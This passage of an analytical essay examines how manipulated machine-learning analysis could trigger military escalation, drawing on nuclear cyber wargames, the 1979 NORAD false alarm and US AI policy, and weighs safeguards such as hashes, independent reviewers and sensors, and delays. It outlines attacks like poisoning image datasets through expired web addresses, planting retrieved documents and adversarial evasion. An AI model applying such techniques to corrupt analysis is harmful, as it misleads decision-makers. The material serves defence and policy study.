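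Schneider's article *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the layout of a network affects which kind of escalation is more likely. Highly centralised nodes make a network efficient, but they can create incentives for deliberate escalation. Entanglement and complexity make inadvertent escalation more likely. Schneider explained on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) that she draws on percolation theory, the mathematics of how a network breaks up as its parts fail. If her argument also holds for analysis, putting many data sources on one platform would make that platform more tempting to attack in a crisis.

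### Are these dangers new?

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) concludes that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. Kunertova led the study for NATO's chief scientist and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It combined a review of technology trends, interviews and a closed expert workshop, followed by the writing of future scenarios. She finds that the consequences are greater than with existing cyber risks, because commanders come to depend on the systems, and speed and opacity leave more room for human error. She also considers people more vulnerable than the data, the algorithms or the computers.

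The workshop participants discussed how NATO should respond to an imagined attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They rejected using a nuclear explosion to disable electronics because they considered it politically unacceptable. Kunertova infers that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether a weapon uses AI.

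This conclusion is reasonable for drones, whose damage everyone can see. It applies less well to a false warning, because leaders then react to damage they expect, which may never come.

Kunertova describes three scenarios. In the mildest, armed forces manage the risks with disciplined cyber security and a reliable power supply. In a less likely but more dangerous one, states come to regard nuclear weapons that destroy electronics as legitimate. In the third, leaders overestimate AI and race for advantages that do not exist. An experiment provides some evidence for this kind of overconfidence, although it studied hacking rather than AI.

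### A wargame with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people behave when they can disable an enemy's nuclear command, or when the enemy can disable theirs. They ran a wargame at eleven locations, including military colleges and universities, with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years of experience.

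Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power. In the first crisis, a neighbour of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, more severe crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from sixteen types of action, and each player then filled in a survey.

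The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first had a cyber exploit, a way into the enemy's nuclear command system that would probably stop the enemy from launching for an unknown length of time. The second learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them. The third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth, a control group, had neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability used almost the same wording, so teams had equal reason to be uncertain about their own exploit and the enemy's.

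| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyber attack on nuclear command, second crisis | Nuclear weapons used, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups combined | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups combined | 0% |

None of the teams that had only the vulnerability fired early, although many strategists had expected vulnerable teams to do so before they lost the ability to fire. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious about nuclear weapons (60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second). The teams with an exploit took greater risks. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and all but four relied on the cyber attack, alone or with other strikes.

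Perhaps most strikingly, nearly a third of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans, although nobody had told them they had it or that it would work. Players also tended to see cyber attacks as less provocative than other options because the attacks were covert. Kunertova's experts ranked cyber operations below physical strikes, though for a different situation, so people evidently disagree about how provocative a cyber attack is.

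Some of these differences are based on few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only the exploit used nuclear weapons, compared with three teams that had both, and that gap could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that having an exploit mattered. If it made no difference, the chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would be in the half with an exploit is less than 1 in 500.

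Vulnerable teams were cautious about firing, but many gave up some control over their weapons. They authorized junior commanders in advance to launch, which is known as predelegation, or planned to automate the launch. One team in the first, milder crisis told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy attacked only the command system. Under that order, a hacker or a fault mistaken for an attack might have started a nuclear war.

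Schneider and colleagues regard predelegation as a serious danger for this reason. Kunertova, by contrast, recommends that NATO delegate some command authority in advance for use when time is short, to avoid both paralysis and escalation. Her advice concerns algorithmic warfare in general, where the weapons may be conventional, but delegation always protects a state against losing contact with its forces while making it easier for someone far from the capital to act on false information.

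### What the game shows about attacks on analysis

The exploit in the game stopped missiles from launching, but every team still received a true account of the crisis. In an attack on analysis, the victim receives a false account without knowing it is false. The game therefore did not test whether a false warning leads to war.

The vulnerable teams' caution may not extend to attacks on analysis either. Several players said they held back because they doubted their weapons would fire. A government that can fire but doubts its warning system may discount the next warning, which would make it less likely to act on a false alarm. Or it may put its forces on alert because it no longer expects any warning.

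Two findings probably hold outside the exercise. Attackers may overrate a covert tool, and a government that learns someone has compromised a system may respond by delegating or automating. Both depend more on what people believe about technology than on what it does. Some caution is still needed, because the researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. The teams also faced no live opponent, so nobody could observe a spiral in which each side reacts to the other.

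A closer test would give half the teams an accurate machine summary and the other half a falsified one, and have the teams play against each other in pairs. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI influences people who make hard decisions.

### Why leaders might hold back

Most teams in the wargame tried to avoid a nuclear war even after an invasion. Only 9% used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and 37% invaded the neighbour in return. One player reported that their team had overruled and impeached its head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A game can't reproduce the fear of a real crisis, but these results do not suggest that one bad report would be enough to start a nuclear war.

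Leaders usually want confirmation before they take a step they can't undo, as officials did when they rechecked the report on the Chinese ship. They also have political reasons to delay, since a war is expensive and a mistaken one may end their careers. Schneider and colleagues note that earlier case studies, experiments and wargames found little or no evidence that cyber operations made crises more violent.

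An attacker would also have trouble reaching the most dangerous systems. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to nuclear command systems and control them covertly. That difficulty gives less protection to the information those systems receive, because some of it comes from networks that are easier to enter.

All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty say that humans must oversee nuclear decisions, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), though it is unclear how far they agree on what that means. SIPRI's researchers think the greater danger is that people will still make the decisions but be less able to judge well, because machine output shapes everything they read beforehand.

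Machine learning may also make war less likely by giving leaders more accurate analysis. According to ScienceBlog, a 2018 RAND study found that better analysis of an adversary's actions could reduce misinterpretation, and that AI might one day make fewer errors than people. Suppose analysts without ML wrongly report a build-up in 10% of quiet months, and ML cuts this to 4%. If attackers then add false reports in another 2%, the total is 6%, and the country is still better off than it was without ML.

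This comparison is fair only if all false reports are equally dangerous, but an attacker can time a false report for a tense week. SIPRI adds that AI is better at puzzles, such as assembling data into a picture, than at mysteries, such as what a rival intends. More accurate launcher counts would help with puzzles but do little to clarify a rival's intentions.

### Should states agree to leave such systems alone?

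Even hostile governments usually share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) proposes building on that interest through confidence-building measures, such as common standards for sharing information and giving notice about military AI. Hoffman and Kim go further and recommend that the United States commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, and encourage China to take similar precautions. RAND advises governments to set clear red lines and to open communication channels with their adversaries.

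Restraint would also protect the attacker, because a state that corrupts its rival's warning system can't control what the rival then believes and may provoke a strike on itself.

The wargame suggests that restraint would be hard. Nearly all the teams that had an exploit used it in the second crisis, including those that knew the enemy could do the same to them. Schneider and colleagues point out that a government would have to give up a valuable weapon without being able to verify that its rivals had done so. China's forces already train to deceive an opponent's AI, as Singer and Graham described, and armed groups would not feel bound by an agreement between states.

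It is also hard to say what the agreement would forbid. Painting a launcher to confuse a classifier is camouflage, which armies have always used, and planting an article is propaganda. Even national rules have gaps. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets.

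Another objection to openness is that it can help attackers. Hoffman and Kim want the United States to explain the safeguards on its systems, so that others worry less about accidents. Kunertova advises NATO to appear resilient while keeping its sensitive AI systems opaque to adversaries, because an enemy who does not understand a system can't easily plan an attack on it. A government could perhaps describe how people check a system's output without describing the system, but explanations that are more useful to a nervous neighbour also give an attacker more information.

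An effective norm against entering missile-warning systems would make each apparent breach more alarming. Suppose rivals now enter each other's systems in 5% of quiet months and in 30% of months before an attack. A state that puts the chance of an attack at 5% should raise it to 24% if it finds an intruder. If the norm cuts the peacetime rate to 1% and leaves the pre-attack rate at 30%, there are far fewer intrusions to misread, but each one should raise the estimate to 61%. The cause might be a single spy who ignored the norm, or a fault that looks like a spy. The norm may still be worthwhile, but states would need a way to talk about apparent breaches before they act on them.

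The best candidate for an agreement between states is probably a narrow promise not to tamper with nuclear warning systems or the data that feeds them. Few actors can reach those systems, and a state that panicked because of tampering would endanger everyone. A general ban on misleading military analysis would require states to give up camouflage and decoys, which none is likely to do.

In the missile base case, a communication channel may be more useful than a ban. The minister could ask the rival about the eighteen launchers before sending the brigade. A denial alone would prove little, but the rival could park its six launchers in the open and uncover its sheds before the next satellite pass. This would help only if someone on the minister's side looked at the image instead of relying on the count.

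## Which safeguards interrupt the spread, and what do they cost?

A government has to decide in advance who will check the model's output, what they will look at, and how long everyone else must wait. Otherwise, the brigade may leave before anyone opens the original image. The government can also try to make the model harder to fool, so that fewer false outputs reach people.

### Strengthening the model or the system around it

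Engineers call a model robust if an outsider can't reliably force it to give a chosen answer. They usually build one by attacking their own model during training and teaching it the right label for each altered input. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) estimates that this takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Robust models are also usually less accurate on normal inputs, because they ignore useful but faint patterns that an attacker can exploit.

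Raff and colleagues calculate when the lost accuracy is worth it. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only if

*z* < *A* × *p*.

For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. Even this figure favors the robust model, because it ignores the cost of training and assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds.

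Attacks on a launcher classifier are presumably rarer than that but more harmful than an ordinary miscount. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit falls to about 0.01 points. If a successful attack also does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 0.9 points. Raff and colleagues advise most companies to look for cheaper protection elsewhere, partly because few people have a reason to attack a model that a company uses only internally. That reason is weaker for an intelligence service, because although its classifier is also internal, a rival controls what the satellite photographs.

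Lohn also favours protection outside the model, because he expects attackers to stay ahead. He wrote many versions of his triceratops attack in one afternoon, none longer than 20 lines of code, whereas a defender may have to retrain the model to stop each new one. Some defences work against attacks that limit the average change per pixel but fail against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. Freezing a model prevents further poisoning but gives attackers a fixed target for evasion.

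He therefore recommends that defenders assume attackers will compromise some components, and design the system so that no single compromised component can cause a disaster, as with the car whose radar makes up for a misread stop sign. In the missile-base case, the minister's staff could refuse to move forces based on a machine count unless a person had also counted the launchers or another sensor had detected them.

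Lohn argues from examples and does not measure how much such designs reduce the risk. He also acknowledges that attackers can compromise several components or find the one on which the others depend. Still, his assumption suits this problem, because ordinary security tools may miss an attack on a model. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Odyssey* that modern malware detectors look for programs that behave abnormally. A model that someone has altered to give wrong answers still runs normally.

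### Controlling what the model learns and reads

The earliest safeguards make false output less likely. For training data, the simplest is to check that nobody has changed a file since it was approved. This check matters because some large public image collections are only lists of web addresses. Each developer downloads the pictures anew, so anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture there. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in two well-known collections.

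One remedy is to publish a hash with each picture's web address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the code. Developers discard any picture whose code no longer matches. The check takes little computation, but it also removes harmless pictures that a website has resized, and it doesn't catch pictures that were already poisoned when the code was calculated.

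Documents that a model retrieves are harder to control because the service needs new ones every day. Blocking known propaganda sites leaves copies on other sites, as the small GDI test suggested. Allowing only approved sources is stricter, but it would exclude an unknown local newspaper that may be the first to report a real build-up. Most alarms from software that screens for poisoned documents are false, as the earlier calculation showed.

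A tool's settings greatly affect how many outsiders the model is exposed to. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), which introduced GenAI.mil to the Marines, lists both answers drawn from documents the user provides and answers drawn from the web. A Marine who uploads three vetted reports exposes the model to far fewer outsiders than one who lets it search the web.

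When an analyst asks what is new about the base, the search could reduce circular reporting by leaving out the service's own assessments and anything that cites them. She would lose only some background, which she could get from a separate search, and her paper from last month could no longer come back to her as confirmation.

### Provenance and labels

Provenance records protect later readers by showing the evidence behind a finding. The most useful entry for a reviewer is probably the original source of each claim, because it shows when three reports derive from one classifier. Services often hide their sources from one another, but they could give each source a code number, which would show when two reports had the same source without identifying it. This would create a security risk, because a spy who collected enough reports with the same number might work out who or what the source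 was.

Some of the necessary records may already exist. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) requires the owners of AI systems to keep prompts and AI-generated content as traceable, auditable official records. People can use these records to reconstruct a false summary afterwards. The records protect someone reading the report only if they stay attached to it, and a reviewer needs time to open them.

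"Written by AI" labels take less work but are less informative. In an experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. Such a label therefore makes readers more sceptical of sound warnings too. If nearly every paper eventually involves some AI, readers will probably stop noticing the label. A label such as "Count by classifier, no person has opened the image" would be more useful because it shows the reviewer which check is missing.

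### Asking analysts to judge first

Next, the analyst decides whether to accept the machine's answer. An interface can hide that answer until she has recorded her own, so she can compare the two and notice any disagreement. In the experiments compared earlier, people who answered first followed wrong advice much less often, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested the idea more directly in 2021. They asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some designs made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask to see it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did. People liked the most effective designs least, which matters to a service that wants its staff to use the software.

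Requiring analysts to form their own judgement before seeing a model's output is practical for images and short texts. An analyst can count the launchers in an image in a minute or two, but to form a view of 200 documents she has to read them, and then she hardly needs the summary. For longer material, a service could require a first judgement only when the answer might lead to the movement of forces, and accept that falsehoods about routine matters will get through more easily.

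Judging first also protects poorly against a falsehood that fits what the analyst already believes, because the falsehood will match the answer she wrote down. And people who have committed to an answer may keep it even when the machine correctly gives a different one.

### Reviewers who return to the original evidence

Adding reviewers is the traditional way to catch what an analyst missed, but how much it helps depends on what they read. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their failures are independent, all three will miss a given error 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

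Now suppose half of each reviewer's failures come from the same machine summary. In 10% of cases the summary misleads all three at once. In the other 90% they fail separately, each about 11% of the time, which brings the individual rate to 20%. The chance that all three miss the error is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.10,

or about 10%, more than twelve times the independent figure. Engineers use calculations like this for common-cause failures in power plants, where two pumps may share one electricity supply.

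The table also includes invented working times of 10 minutes to review the summary and five hours to read the original material. Its figures are based on the assumption that people who read the originals fail independently of everyone else.

| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the error | Total working time |
|---|---|---|
| Three read the summary | 10.1% | 30 minutes |
| Ten read the summary | 10.0% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
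| Two read the summary, one reads the originals | 2.2% | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Three read the originals | 0.8% | 15 hours |

Adding seven more reviewers who read only the summary barely reduces failures, because the summary itself misleads in 10% of cases and the failure rate can't fall below that. Giving one of the three original reviewers the source material cuts failures by more than three-quarters. That reviewer doesn't have to be especially good, since all three would miss only 4.4% of errors together even if that reviewer missed 40%.

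Reviewers cannot realistically be fully independent, because they share training, colleagues and expectations. Those who reviewed the Minab target apparently all started from the same entry, and their repeated reviews did not save the school. Checking the original sources also fails when someone has altered the image file or put dummy launchers on the base. In the Chinese ship case, however, the underlying intelligence was sound, and rechecking it was enough.

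Breast screening programmes have tried to reduce this labour. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every scan. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to estimate the risk in each scan and had only one radiologist read the low-risk ones. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found at least as many cancers. An intelligence service could save time in the same way, but unlike a screening programme, it has to expect deliberate deception. An attacker who could lower the risk score would also remove the second reader.

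Random checks avoid this weakness and help catch launchers that the classifier misses. Suppose a service has 1,000 images a week in which the software found nothing, and analysts open a random 5% of them, or 50. If an attacker hides launchers in one of the 1,000 images every week, the chance that analysts open at least one of the attacker's images within ten weeks is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Checking the missile base every week as well would mean opening one more image, and would fully protect the most important site against a classifier that misses visible launchers.

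### Independent sensors and the warning of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same warning appeared at two Pentagon command centres and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Senior officers held an emergency telephone conference, and missile crews received a preliminary alert. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, although he was not aboard.

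Officers meanwhile checked with the satellite and radar stations that would have detected a real launch. None had detected any missiles, and the officers called off the alert within minutes. Data from a simulated attack that NORAD used for testing had entered the live warning system.

The screens at the four sites showed the same thing because the same computers supplied them, so this was not evidence of an attack. The sensors provided a real check because the false data had entered the system downstream of them, and officers could contact the sensor stations without going through the faulty computers. Having several kinds of sensor would not have helped if officers could have seen the sensor data only on the main display.

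This incident is strong evidence that independent sensors can stop a false warning in time, although the warning was accidental and crude. An attacker who knew about the check might have waited for a radar to break down or tried to falsify both sources. Against dummy launchers, two cameras are hardly better than one, and a radar may detect the same metal shapes. A sensor that measures heat or intercepts radio traffic would be harder to fool, because the attacker would also have to imitate working engines and crews. This protection requires governments to pay for additional satellites and ground stations, and for specialists who can interpret each type of data without the shared software.

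The check also came too late to stop aircraft from taking off, and a few days later the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the incident.

### A delay before irreversible action

A delay gives someone a last chance to expose a false finding that has passed every earlier check. After the hoax on the AP's Twitter account, a ten-minute pause would have been enough, because share prices had recovered by then. Stock exchanges have such pauses. Under thresholds that had taken effect about two weeks before the hoax, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 would normally have stopped trading for 15 minutes. The market fell by only about 1%, so trading continued. A delay that starts only when the damage is large won't catch a small error, but starting it at every small movement would stop normal work.

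Suppose 100 findings appear to require urgent action and 20 of them are false. If waiting 12 hours exposes half of the false ones, this prevents 10 mistaken actions but delays 80 justified ones. Waiting is worthwhile only if a mistaken action does more than eight times as much harm as a delayed one.

Sending a brigade may fail this test because the minister can recall it, and arriving 12 hours after an invasion could be disastrous. A strike on a building usually passes because the building will still be there tomorrow and nobody can undo the strike. The listed naval facility at Minab was such a target. Mobile launchers are harder to judge because they may move before a delayed strike.

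Waiting does less harm if reversible preparations continue during the delay, as when fighters took off in 1979 while officers questioned the radar stations. But the other side can see preparations and may respond to them. An enemy that knows the rule for a fixed delay also knows how long it has before the response begins, which is a reason to keep the exact rule secret.

### Can safeguards cause accidents?

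In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the 1979 alert and other near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. Many of his examples support Perrow's view that some accidents are unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Sagan also argues that adding safeguards can make such systems more dangerous.

The year after the false attack, a safeguard at NORAD helped cause a false warning. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to confirm that the lines worked. Each message had the form of an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip began to replace some zeros with twos, and screens showed missiles that didn't exist. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the warning was false. NORAD afterwards changed the format of the test messages so that they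 no longer resembled a warning.

In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan described two more ways redundancy can fail. People may work less carefully when they know that others will check. If two reviewers each miss 45% of errors because they rely on each other, together they miss about 20% (0.45 × 0.45). One reviewer who misses 20% does as well at half the cost. An organisation may also take greater risks because it feels protected. The officers who reportedly expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence may be an example.

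The high reliability school, which includes Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do better than Perrow's theory would suggest. On American aircraft carriers, they found that crews trained constantly, had several people listen to the same radio circuits, and were ready to let whoever knew most make the decision when the work sped up. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing if the deck is unsafe. These researchers think redundancy works when people tell each other what they see and the organisation welcomes bad news.

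La Porte objected that Sagan had wrongly treated this work as a theory. He said the group had described how certain organisations achieve unusually good results, and had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents. On this reading, the two sides disagree less about whether safeguards can fail than about how much training and culture can compensate.

An intelligence analyst may never learn whether eighteen launchers were really there, whereas a sailor on an aircraft carrier learns within seconds whether a landing was safe. Sagan's warning therefore probably applies more strongly to intelligence analysis than to flight decks. It is a reason to prefer a few checks that rely on different evidence over many sign-offs, and to ask how each new check could itself go wrong.

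### What the rules require

US intelligence agencies already have detailed rules on evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, current version 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and consider alternatives. It assigns percentage ranges to words that express likelihood, so "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. It lists possible deception among the factors that affect a source's credibility. It also strongly encourages analysts to state which sources matter most, which would have helped readers of the Iraq estimate see how much it depended on Curveball.

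Directive 206, also from 2015, requires analytic products to cite and describe their sources so that a reader can trace a judgement back to the reports behind it. Together the two directives would catch many ordinary cascades if analysts had time to follow them fully. Both predate modern language models. A classifier could count as a source or a method under either directive, but neither specifies how to record its version, its known errors or whether a person checked the original. An analyst can cite real reports correctly without mentioning that a model chose and summarised them.

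*AI Data Security*, guidance that the US, British, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies issued together in May 2025, covers the start of the path, when data enters a system. It recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, restricting access and reassessing the risks regularly. According to ExecutiveGov, it also calls for quality control. The recommendations are voluntary, and they don't cover what an analyst should do with a doubtful summary.

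The Pentagon's rules put most of the burden of checking on the user. The U.S. Marine Corps notice warns that GenAI.mil may produce inaccurate or incomplete information, and makes all personnel responsible for verifying the output before official use and accountable for what they produce with it. The notice refers to earlier guidance for details and does not itself specify what counts as verification, so a Marine who asks a second chatbot to check the first might sincerely believe she has complied. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* cites an unnamed official who said the Pentagon also distributed a list that forbids using the tool for targeting or threat evaluation without human validation. One anonymous account is weak evidence, and the word "validation" also leaves unclear what check is required.

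Software developers have stricter instructions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a policy that took effect on 8 September 2026. It classes AI-generated code as unverified input, requires people to approve AI changes to functions critical for security or safety, and has teams record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The policy covers only software, but a similar rule for analysis would treat a machine's launcher count as unverified until someone had opened the image, and would keep that status attached when other offices reused the number.

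No equivalent seems to bind all analysts. Officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to The Indian Express. Some also said that rapid adoption pressures analysts to share information faster, which makes any duty to verify it harder to meet.

Presidential policy has moved towards faster adoption of AI. A memorandum of June 2026, known as NSPM-11, keeps human accountability but drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) emphasises that commanders and agency heads remain accountable at every level. The memorandum's standard includes testing before use and monitoring afterwards, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo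 Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the value of a standard depends on the means to verify it.

The Pentagon appears to have limited means of safeguarding its AI systems. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials for three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, and officials for four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The principles come from a 2021 memo that does not have the force of an instruction. The office that helps teach them was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The sample was small and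 some projects were at an early stage, so the survey is better evidence that gaps exist than of how common they are.

### Why "a human in the loop" is not enough

A human in the loop may be unable to notice an error or may lack the time to look for it. Officials often answer worries about military AI by saying that a human remains in the loop, but there was one when the analyst sent out the report on the Chinese ship, and there were several when planners approved the school in Minab as a target.

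Accountability is not a sufficient safeguard. Kahn notes that US policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgement, which is broader than direct control, and expects armed forces to assign responsibility for AI accidents as they do when a ship runs aground. Assigning blame afterwards may encourage care, but when researchers made pilots accountable for their use of automation, the pilots did not make significantly fewer errors.

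A description of a human safeguard should at least state what evidence the person sees besides the machine's output, how long they have, and what happens if they refuse. "An officer approves each target" might mean that the officer looks at a yellow box on a screen for 72 seconds. A safeguard that could have stopped the strike on Minab is to have an officer who has not seen the software's label compare a new image with the target record, and to let that officer postpone the strike without asking a superior. This takes much longer, so a commander with 1,000 recommendations an hour could apply it to very few of them.

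Refusal records give some indication of whether the safeguard works. If 1% of findings are false, a reviewer who has approved 1,000 findings without refusing any has probably let about ten false ones through. A reviewer who refuses often is not necessarily better, since some of the refused findings may be sound.

Airports use a more direct test, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. An intelligence service could likewise plant false findings in its reviewers' work and count how many they catch. The service would have to remove every planted finding before it reached a commander, because the false attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 came from test data.
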